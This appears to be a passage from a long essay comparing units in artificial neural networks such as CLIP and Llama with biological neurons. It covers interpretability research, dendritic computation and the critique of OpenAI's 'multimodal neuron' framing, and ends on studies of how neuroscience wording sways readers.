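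Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, look for patterns across many units instead of directions. They note that only a small fraction of a network's units have a single meaning. To find the pattern for a recurring word such as "cheese", they average each unit's activity over the word's appearances and keep the units that stay close to their average. Putting such a pattern into the network made it produce the related concept. The method still depends on which units the network has, but no unit has to mean anything by itself.

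### A return to units in 2026

Learned features also leave part of a layer's activity unexplained, and an autoencoder takes extra training. Partly for these reasons, some researchers have gone back to studying units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put units at an unfair disadvantage. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, each feed-forward layer calculates its units' outputs and then mixes them with a matrix before adding them to the running state. Earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with the mixed numbers, which have no privileged basis, rather than with the units' own outputs.

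Arora's team had a model choose between "are" and "is" in sentences such as "The parents ...". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average output. Keeping units required about a hundredth as many components as keeping the mixed numbers. With a better method for estimating the effects, about 200 units reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and units did as well as autoencoder features. The team suggests that the privileged basis is the reason. The sentences followed four simple templates, so the result may not extend to behaviour that is harder to define than grammatical number.

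Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model without choosing a behaviour in advance. They ran ten million texts through it, recorded which units contributed most to each prediction, and grouped units that kept appearing together. One group of six units, spread over six layers, makes the model more likely to predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The team measured how far the predicted probabilities moved when they removed units, on a scale where 0 means no change. Removing the six units gave a median of 4.99. Those six layers contain 86,016 units. Removing all of them except the six and four others that rank among the most important for more than a fifth of texts gave 0.053.

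Removing any one of the six units hardly changed the predictions, so here the group is a better candidate for a natural part than the unit. In other cases, the unit can be the better candidate. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the average change from 0.05 to 7.37.

The groups cover a small part of what the model does. For 10.3% of new texts, the team found a group of up to 128 units that was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. Many of the groups handle stock phrases. The method considers only the last token of each text and puts each unit in a single group at a time, so it probably misses some groups. Shilov's team also cites a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, who helped use GPT-4 to label GPT-2 units. He proposes that many units that seem polysemantic respond to patterns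 that are related in ways people don't recognize. If he is right, the shortage of units is less severe than the superposition hypothesis implies.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with cells. A cell has mixed selectivity if it responds to several unrelated things. Suppose one cell fires 5 spikes per second faster when a monkey sees a face and also 5 faster when the monkey has to press a button. Another fires 5 faster for the face and 5 slower for the button. As in the rotation example, you can't always tell from either cell alone whether there is a face, but adding the two changes gives 10 if there is one and 0 if there isn't.

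Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the brain uses codes like this. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues found that they could still decode the details of a task from the activity of many cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, after leaving out the cells selective for those details. This shows that the information doesn't depend on selective cells, but it is not evidence of superposition, because two cells can carry two features in mixed form even when there are enough cells for each feature to have its own.

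Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used one method to look for superposition in both networks and brains. They grouped images by the activity the images evoked and treated the centre of each group as a direction. They then used an image-comparison program to score each direction, and each single unit or cell, by how similar the five images that activated it most were. In a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, the directions scored higher than the 256 units in the layer.

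The same happened in the monkey visual cortex, in recordings from 449 sites while monkeys viewed 1,379 pictures and from 159 cells in a face-selective area while they viewed 2,100 pictures of faces. It also happened in functional MRI scans of people, though these record small cubes of tissue that each contain many cells. In the scans, the directions matched better between people and between sessions than the cubes did.

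The results fit superposition, but there are simpler explanations. The method finds directions by grouping images that evoke similar activity, and similar images tend to do so, so the images that most excite a direction are likely to look alike. Klindt's team found higher scores for directions than for units even in untrained networks, which have not learned any features. A direction can also be easier to interpret than a unit because the features are rotated relative to the units' axes, even if there are no more features than units. The scores stayed the same when the team looked for 512 directions among the 256 units, as superposition predicts, but this could also happen without superposition, because a large group of similar images can usually be split into two smaller groups of similar images.

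### Comparing populations

Moving from single neurons to populations makes the comparison between networks and brains more plausible in one respect, since both can spread information over many neurons that are hard to interpret individually. It also makes the comparison less striking. A rotated layer of a network can do the same work as the original, but a brain can't be rotated in this way, because each cell sends its own spikes along its own axon and two cells' signals combine only where they reach the same third cell. A cell with mixed selectivity is therefore still a part of the brain, even if it may be a poor place to look for a concept, whereas a position in a transformer's running state need not be a natural part of the network.

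Superposition also fits concept cells badly. It explains mixed responses by a shortage of units, but the medial temporal lobe has tens of thousands of cells for every person, place or object that an adult recognizes. A shortage therefore can't explain why one cell responds to both an airplane and Leslie Nielsen, unless the region also has to store something far more numerous, such as every event a person remembers. The evidence for mixed coding comes mostly from the prefrontal and visual cortex, so a comparison based on populations has to rely mainly on cells from those areas. They are very different from the Halle Berry cell, which made the comparison famous and comes from the medial temporal lobe, where each thing activates less than about 1% of the cells.

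## What a living neuron computes that a unit does not

A cell's membrane makes it a more natural part of its system than most units are, but how closely it resembles a unit also depends on what it computes. Like a unit, a cell combines its inputs, but it sends out spikes at particular moments, and its dendrites change incoming signals before they reach the cell body. The cell's type, the chemicals around it and its past activity affect how it turns inputs into spikes.

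### Spikes and their timing

The integrate-and-fire model, the simplest common model of a spiking cell, shows why timing matters. Each incoming spike raises or lowers the model's voltage, the effect fades, and the model fires and resets when its voltage crosses a threshold. Suppose each spike adds 5 millivolts, 63% of the effect fades within 20 milliseconds, and the threshold is 12 millivolts above the resting voltage. Three spikes that arrive together add 15 millivolts, so the model fires. If the same spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the voltage peaks at about 7.5 millivolts above rest and the model does not fire. A unit that receives only the number of spikes gives the same output in both cases.

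The order of the inputs can matter too. According to *Discrimination and learning of temporal input sequences in a cerebellar Purkinje cell*, Branco and colleagues showed in experiments and simulations that pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex, can tell sequences of inputs apart. In a simulated branch with nine synapses, the voltage that reached the cell body depended on the order in which the synapses became active.

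Solinsky and Pakhomov criticize the comparison between units and cells partly because they think a single number cannot represent a spike, which they liken to a complex message. Beniaguev's *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) instead describes the spike as a stereotyped signal that works like a binary 0 or 1. The two descriptions are compatible if the message lies in when a cell fires rather than in the shape of each spike.

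### Dendrites that do part of the work

The end branches of a pyramidal cell's dendrites act as independent nonlinear subunits, so the effect of two inputs together on a branch differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) notes that researchers often treat a cell instead as a point at which every synapse has the same chance to affect the output.

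One cause is the NMDA receptor, a protein at excitatory synapses. When a sending cell releases neurotransmitter, AMPA receptors let a brief current into the receiving cell regardless of its voltage. NMDA receptors let in a large current only if the voltage around them is already raised, and their current lasts for tens of milliseconds. A synapse therefore has more effect when its neighbours are also active.

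According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting the output of a pyramidal cell requires an artificial network with at least two layers. One layer corresponds to the dendritic branches and the other to the threshold at the cell body. Such early studies tried to predict a simulated cell's average firing rate, which is much easier than predicting the moment of each spike.

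### An artificial copy of a simulated cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network has to be to predict a neuron's spikes to the millisecond. They used another team's detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into short segments and calculates the currents through 12 types of ion channel in each. Beniaguev's team fed random spikes into excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the dendrites, recorded when the simulated cell fired, and trained networks to predict its output from the same input. The result applies to real neurons only as far as the simulation is accurate.

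Networks in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer failed, however many layers they had. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every moment, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. Each channel is one set of weights that gives a separate output for each moment. The version published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers.

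The team then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, leaving only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units now predicted the spikes just as well. It gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, which had mattered when the NMDA receptors were present. The tuft consists of the branches furthest from the cell body, where feedback from distant parts of the cortex usually arrives. In this simulation, NMDA receptors therefore account for most of the network depth needed and give the far branches much of their influence on the cell's spikes.

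| Simulated target | Network that copied it | Area under the ROC curve for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire model with 100 synapses | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Complete layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

Beniaguev and colleagues conclude that the cortex is "deeper" than its wiring suggests, because each cell performs a computation that takes several layers of artificial units. But in their scheme, only the first-layer weights of the network that copies the cell correspond to synapses that can learn. The later layers stand for fixed properties of the cell, so a cell cannot learn as flexibly as a seven-layer network.

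### Why "a thousand units per cell" is a loose summary

Solinsky and Pakhomov cite the study by Beniaguev's team when they write that it can take 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the research centre where the team worked, gives 600 to 900. The study's network has seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 in total, so both figures count channels. A channel is not much like an ordinary unit, because it reads a stretch of past input and repeats its calculation every millisecond.

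Beniaguev's team also calls the size of its network an upper bound. Training may have missed a smaller network that does as well, or one might exist among the kinds of network the team didn't try, since it tried only two. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* that a much smaller network could do as well. Their model keeps a short list of memory values that fade at different rates, much as a cell's voltage does. At each moment, a single hidden layer updates the list using the new input and the old values.

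| Network type | Adjustable numbers needed to match the simulated cell |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory model | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory model that first sums neighbouring synapses | 8,000 |

The version with 53,000 parameters has about 20 memory values and a hidden layer of about 40 units. By that count, a cell equals about 60 units rather than 1,000, but both counts depend on the model as well as the cell. The convolutional network needed millions of weights because it has no memory and must recompute everything from a record of past inputs. Spieler and colleagues found that simplifying the smaller model's hidden layer made its predictions much worse, which confirms that the cell does more than one unit.

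A model can also score high on accuracy and still miss some of what a cell does. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a pyramidal cell in the hippocampus with inputs like those an animal receives while running around a circular track. A two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body, as much as deeper networks did. But it missed small, brief bumps in the voltage, which come from sodium spikes in the dendrites and strongly influence when the cell fires. Even models designed to capture these bumps explained less than 70% of their variation.

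The area under the ROC curve was similar for predictions of the cell's spikes made with and without the bumps, although other measures showed a clear loss without them. Suppose a cell fires once a second and a model predicts its activity for every millisecond. An area of 0.991 means that the moment of the spike gets a higher prediction than 99.1% of the other 999 moments, so about nine moments without a spike still rank above it. The area is close to 1 despite these errors because the cell is silent almost all the time.

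### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, is the standard example of a function that a single unit cannot compute. Suppose a unit is active, meaning that its weighted sum plus bias is above 0, exactly when exclusive-or is true. The four pairs of inputs then set four conditions on the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b.

| First input | Second input | Exclusive-or | Weighted sum plus bias | Has to be |
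|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | 0 or less |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b | above 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b | above 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b | 0 or less |

Adding the two middle rows gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last rows gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights and bias can satisfy both. The same holds for any activation function that never falls as its input rises, including the rectifier.

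Three units can compute the exclusive-or of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The first adds the inputs, and the second adds them and subtracts 1, both with a rectifier. The third subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the input pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A single unit could also compute exclusive-or if its activation function rose and then fell, so that a total of 1 made it active and a total of 2 did not.

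Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that some human dendrites respond in roughly this way. In pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, they found calcium spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to cause them and smaller when it was stronger. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes the study as one of the first two to make patch-clamp recordings from dendrites in the human cortex, using a glass pipette sealed onto the membrane.

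The recordings showed the rise and fall, but the exclusive-or came from a computer model based on them. In the model, either of two groups of inputs set off a calcium spike in the main upper dendrite on its own, but both together did not. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the compartment around the cell body as computing "or", because it fired when either or both groups were active. Different parts of one cell may therefore compute different functions, so an exclusive-or in a dendrite does not guarantee one in the cell's output.

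Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested in simulations whether the effect could reach the output. They required three models of human cells to produce a spike at the cell body when either group of inputs was active alone, but not when both were. This worked whether the synapses sat close together on one branch or were spread over several, but failed when all the synapses became active at the same instant. The cell also falls silent only when the input is strong enough to hold the dendrite's voltage so high that the dendrite cannot produce further spikes. Li and colleagues show that a cell could compute exclusive-or under realistic conditions, but nobody has yet shown that a person's brain relies on this.

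### Cell types, chemicals and learning

In most artificial networks, all the units in a layer use the same function and differ only in their weights and biases. By Beniaguev's estimate, the brain has hundreds of cell types, which differ in their ion channels, branch shapes, transmitters and the ways their synapses change. These differences affect what a connection does. In the cortex and hippocampus, one type of inhibitory cell forms synapses on the far dendrites of pyramidal cells, and another forms them close to the cell body. Inhibition on a far branch can cancel the inputs to that branch without affecting inputs to other branches, whereas a unit's negative weight lowers its total input regardless of the other inputs.

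Neurons also release dozens of transmitters and other signalling molecules, some of which spread through the fluid between cells and alter the responses of many cells. The best-known example is the small circuit that moves the stomach in crabs and lobsters, which can switch between rhythms when the chemicals around it change, although its wiring stays the same. A map of the connections alone would not show which rhythm the circuit will produce. In a trained network, by contrast, the weights and the input determine every output, apart from any randomness that the developers add.

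Artificial and biological networks differ in how and when they learn. During training, backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the network's error, and the training algorithm uses this to adjust all the weights together. CLIP's weights then stay fixed during use. Synapses change with local activity, and the amount of calcium entering the receiving cell strongly affects how they change. Synapses also keep changing throughout life, which could explain how some concept cells came to respond to something new within a single session.

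Living neurons and artificial units may differ more in their learning rules than in what they can learn. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, applied Rosenblatt's learning rule to a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell, which learned to sort up to 2,000 input patterns into two groups. Other researchers have proposed ways dendrites could carry the error signals that backpropagation needs. These models show what cells could do, but it remains unclear how closely learning in the brain resembles either rule.

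### Activity without input

Cells can fire without a stimulus, as concept cells do during recall and sleep, whereas CLIP's units need an input. This difference could exist even if every cell were a simple unit, because a network whose units feed back into each other can keep itself active.

Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, provides evidence for this from mice. He recorded each cell as active or silent in short windows of time, and predicted its state from the states of other cells:

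probability of being active = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here each x is 1 if another cell is active and 0 if it is silent, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. This is the formula of a unit. Lynn chose the weights so that the model matched how often each pair of cells was active together, and assumed nothing about combinations of inputs.

| Recording | Cells recorded | Inputs needed for a typical cell | Variability explained |
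|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus, running on a virtual track | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, viewing natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

The results for the mouse visual cortex were almost the same when the mice saw no images, so spontaneous activity does not seem to need a different kind of calculation within each cell.

Lynn's results are the strongest evidence against the view that a unit is far too simple to stand in for a cell. They also seem to conflict with the exclusive-or result, since his model would explain nothing about a cell that computed exclusive-or. If the two inputs are each on half the time, the cell is active half the time whether the first input is on or off, so neither input alone carries any information about the cell's activity. Yet in the hippocampus the model correctly predicted 99.85% of the rates at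 which three cells were active together.

But the two kinds of study test different things. Lynn used 30-millisecond windows in the hippocampus, so he could not test whether a model predicts spikes to the millisecond, as Beniaguev's team did. For each cell he checked 100 randomly chosen groups, which would rarely include the particular pair of inputs that a dendrite combines in an unusual way. His "inputs" are the cells whose activity best predicts the target cell's activity in the same window. Some may receive signals from the target instead of sending them, and others may only share a source of input with it. Lynn accepts that his weights need not be the strengths of synapses. A unit can predict what a cell does on a coarse scale, but this does not show that the cell works like a unit.

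### Idealized neurons and their critics

Every science uses models that leave things out. A physicist who ignores air resistance can still explain why a longer pendulum swings more slowly, because air resistance is not the cause. In 2020, the philosopher Catherine Stinson defended artificial neurons in a similar way, arguing that they are idealized models that can explain something about the mind despite differing from real neurons in many respects. He et al. cite a related remark by David Marr, who thought that to understand how birds fly, one should start with aerodynamics and not with the material of feathers.

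This defence works only if the omitted details do not affect the thing to be explained. The integrate-and-fire model is adequate for showing that the timing of inputs matters, but not for predicting what the far branches of a layer 5 cell contribute. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues more specifically that biological details matter for understanding an algorithm when they limit which algorithms a brain can learn and shape what single cells respond to. Its examples include place cells, which each fire at one spot, and grid cells, which each fire at many evenly spaced spots. The paper argues that knowing these responses helped researchers see that place cells serve memory and grid cells serve learning about space in general.

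Critics doubt that we can know in advance which details are safe to leave out. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta warns that neuroscientists simplify the brain because they could not study it otherwise, and that a simplified model's success does not show that the brain is that simple. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, including on metabolism, and that in a brain the program cannot be cleanly separated from the machinery that runs it. If so, a copy of the brain's calculations could lack something essential even if every calculation were right.

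In his thesis, Beniaguev suggests a reason to expect such a line. He speculates that evolution favours parts that connect in standard ways, such as through spikes, because it can then improve each part without disturbing the others. If cells communicate mainly through spikes, a replacement that sent the same spikes at the same moments might do just as well. He calls some of these ideas hunches, and cells also signal through the fluid between them, which is a reason to doubt that spikes are the whole interface. Seth's argument is specifically about consciousness, so someone could accept it and still think that a network can model how people recognize faces.

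### Which resemblances survive

Artificial and biological networks can respond similarly despite these differences. In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, networks trained to recognize speech predicted spikes in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys, in windows as short as 20 milliseconds. For some recording sites, they accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could explain, although nobody had trained their internal layers to match the monkeys' neural activity. Each prediction used a whole layer, so the results do not show that single units correspond to single cells.

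The claim that living neurons and artificial units compute in similar ways is harder to defend. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), much of a pyramidal cell's complexity is inside the cell, whereas a transformer's complexity is in the interactions between simple units. A cell may therefore compute more like a small network than like a single unit. Network designers can also choose more complex units. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes a trade-off between many simple neurons and fewer complex ones when the total number of parameters is fixed.

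The evidence about dendrites comes from recordings and simulations of cells in rodent and human cortex, and from a simulated cell of the rodent hippocampus. Nobody has measured what the dendrites of a concept cell do, because the wires implanted in patients lie outside the cells and pick up only their spikes. The hippocampal simulation is the closest match to a concept cell, and it suggests that a single sum of inputs would miss part of what determines when the cell spikes. The simulation does not show that this timing matters for recognizing Halle Berry, and the recordings that made the Halle Berry cell famous counted spikes over 700 milliseconds.

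Whether a unit could have a similar role in a mind depends on what that role requires. A concept cell that helps to form memories has to change what it responds to, and it has to fire when the picture it responds to is absent. Engineers could build a network whose units do both, and on Stinson's view that network might explain something about memory, even if its units were simple. For someone who agrees with Seth, it would still be an open question whether the network experiences remembering.

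## What the word neuron adds to claims about AI models

A reader can infer very little about an AI model from the word "neuron" alone. CLIP's engineers call its units neurons, although CLIP keeps no record of the pictures it has processed, and engineers who built a network that could remember would probably use the same word. But the word usually comes with a comparison to a famous biological cell, or with a modifier such as "concept", "knowledge" or "happiness", and these additions suggest much more.

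### How OpenAI worded the comparison

In a 2021 post, OpenAI used the same name for brain cells and for units in its CLIP model. The post begins with the discovery by Quian Quiroga's team that "the human brain possesses multimodal neurons", and two paragraphs later OpenAI announces the discovery of multimodal neurons in CLIP. Quian Quiroga's team had called the cells' responses invariant. Readers who first meet "multimodal neuron" as the name of something in the brain will naturally assume that the CLIP units are the same kind of thing.

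"Multimodal" is also a loose word for the cells reported in 2005. Photographs, drawings and written names are all visual, so only the later experiments with spoken names involved a second sense. Goh's team suggested that the match between CLIP's image network and its text network might be the closer parallel to a cell that responds to a spoken name, but they found it less interesting because OpenAI had trained CLIP to produce it.

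The post adds that many of the units' categories "appear to mirror" cells that researchers had found in patients, and lists emotions, animals and famous people. But researchers like to show patients these subjects and people like to put them on the internet, which could explain some of the overlap. The post also describes units that seem to count, respond to styles of art or detect digital editing, without claiming that the brain has counterparts. The brain may have them, but researchers have little time with each patient and little reason to spend it on edited photographs.

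OpenAI's boldest phrase is "common mechanism", by which it meant abstraction, or responding in the same way to things that look different. But abstraction is a result that many different mechanisms can produce.

The article that Goh's team published alongside the post includes two cautions that the post omits. The team wrote that the term "concept neurons" "might encourage people to overinterpret these artificial neurons". They preferred to think of the units as the visual version of a topic feature, which in a language model is active for words on one subject, such as weddings or tax. They also pointed out that the units respond to things associated with their concept, unlike a grandmother neuron as many neuroscientists understand it.

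Goh's team didn't always follow its own advice. The article describes the Spider-Man unit as one that "knows his secret identity, Peter Parker". It also discusses "emotion neurons" at length, including a happiness neuron that responds to smiles and to words like "joy". In a note, the team explains that these units respond to cues and don't necessarily correspond to what the people in the pictures feel. The team didn't add a similar note about whether CLIP itself feels these emotions, presumably because it didn't expect anyone to think so.

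### What the shortened quotation left out

When Goh's team shortened Quian Quiroga's remark to *New Scientist*, they cut the phrase about memory and also what he said next. He went on to say that this transformation underlies our ability to understand the world, and that "It's not enough to see something familiar and match it." He said that plugging visual information into "the rich tapestry of memory" brings it to life. OpenAI trained CLIP only to match pictures with texts, so the full remark contrasts concept cells with the kind of thing CLIP does, while the shortened version seems to describe something they have in common. The full wording is in a note, and readers who skip it will miss the contrast.

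The remark was made to a magazine, but evidence supports it. A role in memory helps explain why concept cells are in the hippocampus and neighbouring regions. It would also account for features that would be odd in a system for recognizing pictures, such as the cells' late responses.

Much of what we mean by "concept" also depends on memory. Someone who has a concept of Halle Berry can pick her out of a set of photographs. They can also recall the film in which they first saw her, and if they hear that she has a new one coming out, they can remember it the next day. CLIP can pick her out of the photographs but can't do the rest.

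### The argument about borrowed weight

The complaint that the comparison gives AI models unearned credibility is easier to assess as a series of steps.

1. Researchers call certain cells concept cells because of several kinds of evidence, including what the cells respond to, what patients report, when the cells fire during recall, how their responses change with learning, and where they are.
2. For CLIP's units, researchers have established only selectivity and invariance.
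3. A shared name should raise our confidence only in properties that researchers have established for both.
4. So calling a unit a neuron, or comparing it to a concept cell, should not raise our confidence that a model remembers, understands or experiences anything.

Step 3 needs a defence, because analogies often do justify conclusions that go beyond what anyone has observed. A palaeontologist can infer a good deal about an animal from a single tooth because teeth and digestion evolved together in animals with common ancestors. There is no similar link between selectivity and memory in CLIP, since its training on captions is enough to explain why it has a unit for Spider-Man.

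The same point holds in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model understands who Spider-Man is, which is odds of 1 to 9. To update those odds after finding a Spider-Man unit, they should multiply them by

probability of finding the unit if the model understands / probability of finding it if the model does not

Calling a unit a neuron doesn't change how likely it is to appear in a network that understands, or in one that doesn't. If those probabilities are 60% and 30%, finding the unit doubles the odds that the network understands, which raises a 10% chance to about 18%. If both are 60%, the chance stays at 10%. For CLIP, the two probabilities are probably close, because matching captions rewards such a unit whether or not the network understands anything.

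Step 2 is a factual claim, and it holds better for some kinds of evidence than for others.

| Evidence behind "concept cell" | In patients | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| One person or thing evokes a response however it appears | Yes, for pictures, written names and sometimes spoken names | Yes in CLIP, for pictures and written words |
| Firing follows what the patient reports seeing | Yes, for brief pictures and blended faces | No counterpart in CLIP |
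| Firing during recall, with no picture present | Yes | Impossible in CLIP, and only a loose parallel in small networks that hold lists of words |
| New responses within one session | Yes, though some may be reminders | No, because CLIP's weights stay fixed in use |
| Location in a region that people need for new memories | Yes | No counterpart in CLIP |
| Switching neurons off or on changes behaviour | No direct test on concept cells | Yes, mostly for groups of units in other networks |

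The test with patients' reports is hard to repeat on CLIP because it relies on one picture evoking different responses at different times, and CLIP always gives the same output for the same picture. Researchers could instead blend Spider-Man with another character in varying proportions and check whether the unit's output changes at the point where CLIP's label does. A match would link the unit to the label, but a label is weaker evidence than a person's report of what they saw.

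Language models come closer on learning, because they can use an association from earlier in the same text. A counterpart to Ison's result would be a unit that responds to Jennifer Aniston and starts responding to the Eiffel Tower after a sentence places her there. But the unit might be responding to her name, which is still available to the model from earlier in the text, much as the tower might have reminded the patient of her.

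In the last row of the table, the evidence is stronger for the network than for the brain. The claim that concept cells help form memories has not been directly tested, so it is less secure than the name suggests. Anyone who applies a strict standard of evidence to claims about CLIP's units should apply the same standard to claims about concept cells.

### Real objects and premature mechanisms

Solinsky and Pakhomov trace part of the problem to the word "neuron". Biological neurons are real objects that people can measure, study and manipulate. In their view, researchers "erroneously bestowed" this status on the artificial neuron by analogy. They make a similar complaint about "vector", a word from physics, where a vector's three numbers often stand for distances along three axes. They argue that both words encouraged early interpretability researchers to assume that each position in a network's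 list of numbers means something.

Their criterion doesn't separate units from cells, because researchers can measure and manipulate a unit far more easily than a cell. But a unit may lack a boundary that doesn't depend on how people describe the network. The rotation argument makes the criticism fair for the positions in BERT's list of numbers but much weaker for the CLIP units. Solinsky and Pakhomov also give no evidence that the words caused the assumption. Most people given a list of numbers would first check the positions one at a time, whatever the list was called.

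They also use a metaphor of their own, calling the features of a sparse autoencoder "symbols" in an alien language and comparing the listing of their meanings to the deciphering of cuneiform. But they define a feature's meaning by its place in a causal chain, in which prompts cause a model's internal activity, which causes its output. A reader who knows this definition is unlikely to be misled by the word "symbol".

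Hu and colleagues criticize the inference that an object revealed by an interpretability method is automatically a mechanism, rather than the use of the word "neuron". In their account, neuroscientists first proposed gnostic cells and face cells to explain how the brain represents objects. They then turned to the information that many cells carry together, and later to how the activity of a whole population changes over time. Interpretability researchers also began with units that seemed to detect objects, then found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance.

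This history suggests that the word "neuron" doesn't deserve most of the blame. Konorski and Barlow moved from selective responses to a theory of perception while writing about real cells, so renaming the units in AI models would not remove the temptation to make the same move. The history is also fairly encouraging, because interpretability researchers have moved faster. Hu's team dates the first reports of object-detecting units to 2014, and Morcos's test of whether selective units matter came out in 2018.

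### In defence of the word

The simplest defence of "neuron" is that it is an old technical term. Engineers have called the formula a neuron for more than sixty years, and programmers talk about memory, viruses and bugs without confusing each other. Specialists also limit the word's use to some extent. Elhage's team reserves it for the axes that a network's design makes special, and Goh's team rejected the term "concept neurons".

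Specialists also use the word loosely. For example, they ask a model to complete "this neuron activates for ..." when labelling features that are not neurons in any technical sense. The defence of "neuron" also doesn't cover the words attached to it. In "knowledge neuron", the disputed word is "knowledge", and critics of that name accept that the units affect a model's answers. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (2026), a blog essay, argues against using any terms from neuroscience and cognitive science for generative models, while granting that AI has had fruitful connections with those fields.

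Another defence is that the comparison is useful. He and colleagues list neuroscience methods that interpretability researchers could use, such as mapping how strongly a neuron responds as some feature of the input varies, or comparing how two systems arrange the same set of stimuli. Neuroscientists have argued that cells with mixed selectivity make the brain's representations more flexible, whereas interpretability researchers mostly treat polysemantic units as an obstacle. He and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists could try sparse autoencoders, and that interpretability researchers could ask what a network gains from polysemantic units.

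These are good reasons for researchers in the two fields to talk to each other, but weaker reasons for thinking that a unit is like a cell. He's team points out that methods for comparing arrangements of stimuli suit both kinds of network because they ignore many details of how individual neurons work. These methods would work equally well if everyone called artificial neurons "units".

A claim by He et al. also shows how a shared label can mislead. They write that researchers have found grandmother neurons in some brain regions, such as the Halle Berry cell, and in some artificial networks, such as a unit that tracks the sentiment of a text and another that detects airplanes. But Quian Quiroga's group, which recorded the Halle Berry cell, rejected that interpretation of it. A unit that tracks sentiment responds to a property of nearly any text, which is very different from responding to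 one familiar person.

Another defence of the comparison is that a brain and a network trained to meet similar demands may arrive at similar codes, which would give the resemblance a cause. Goh's team found some support for this. OpenAI had trained an earlier version of CLIP to predict captions instead of matching them, and its features seemed "pretty similar" to those of the later version. The face unit in the older Inception v1, which learned from category labels, did not respond to the same range of inputs. Training on captions therefore seems to produce that range, and people also learn names and faces together.

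Similar demands on brains and models mainly predict similar responses, and that part of the comparison already had support. Birds and bats both fly, but their wings are built differently. Hu's team recommends treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world outside it, then testing that hypothesis without relying on the model. For OpenAI's "common mechanism", that would mean testing whether the brain also uses whatever procedure researchers find in CLIP.

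### Whether brain language makes explanations more convincing

The argument that the word "neuron" gives claims about AI models credibility borrowed from neuroscience assumes that mentioning the brain affects what people believe. Psychologists have tested a similar idea. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) suspected that even irrelevant neuroscience makes people less critical of an explanation. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original study's method and reports a modified replication.

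Participants read about a psychological finding and an explanation of it. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a reason, for example that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, while a bad one only restated the finding by noting that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added the irrelevant claim that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe. Participants rated how satisfying the explanation was, from −3 to 3.

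The 2008 study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts' ratings. It made good explanations less satisfying to experts.

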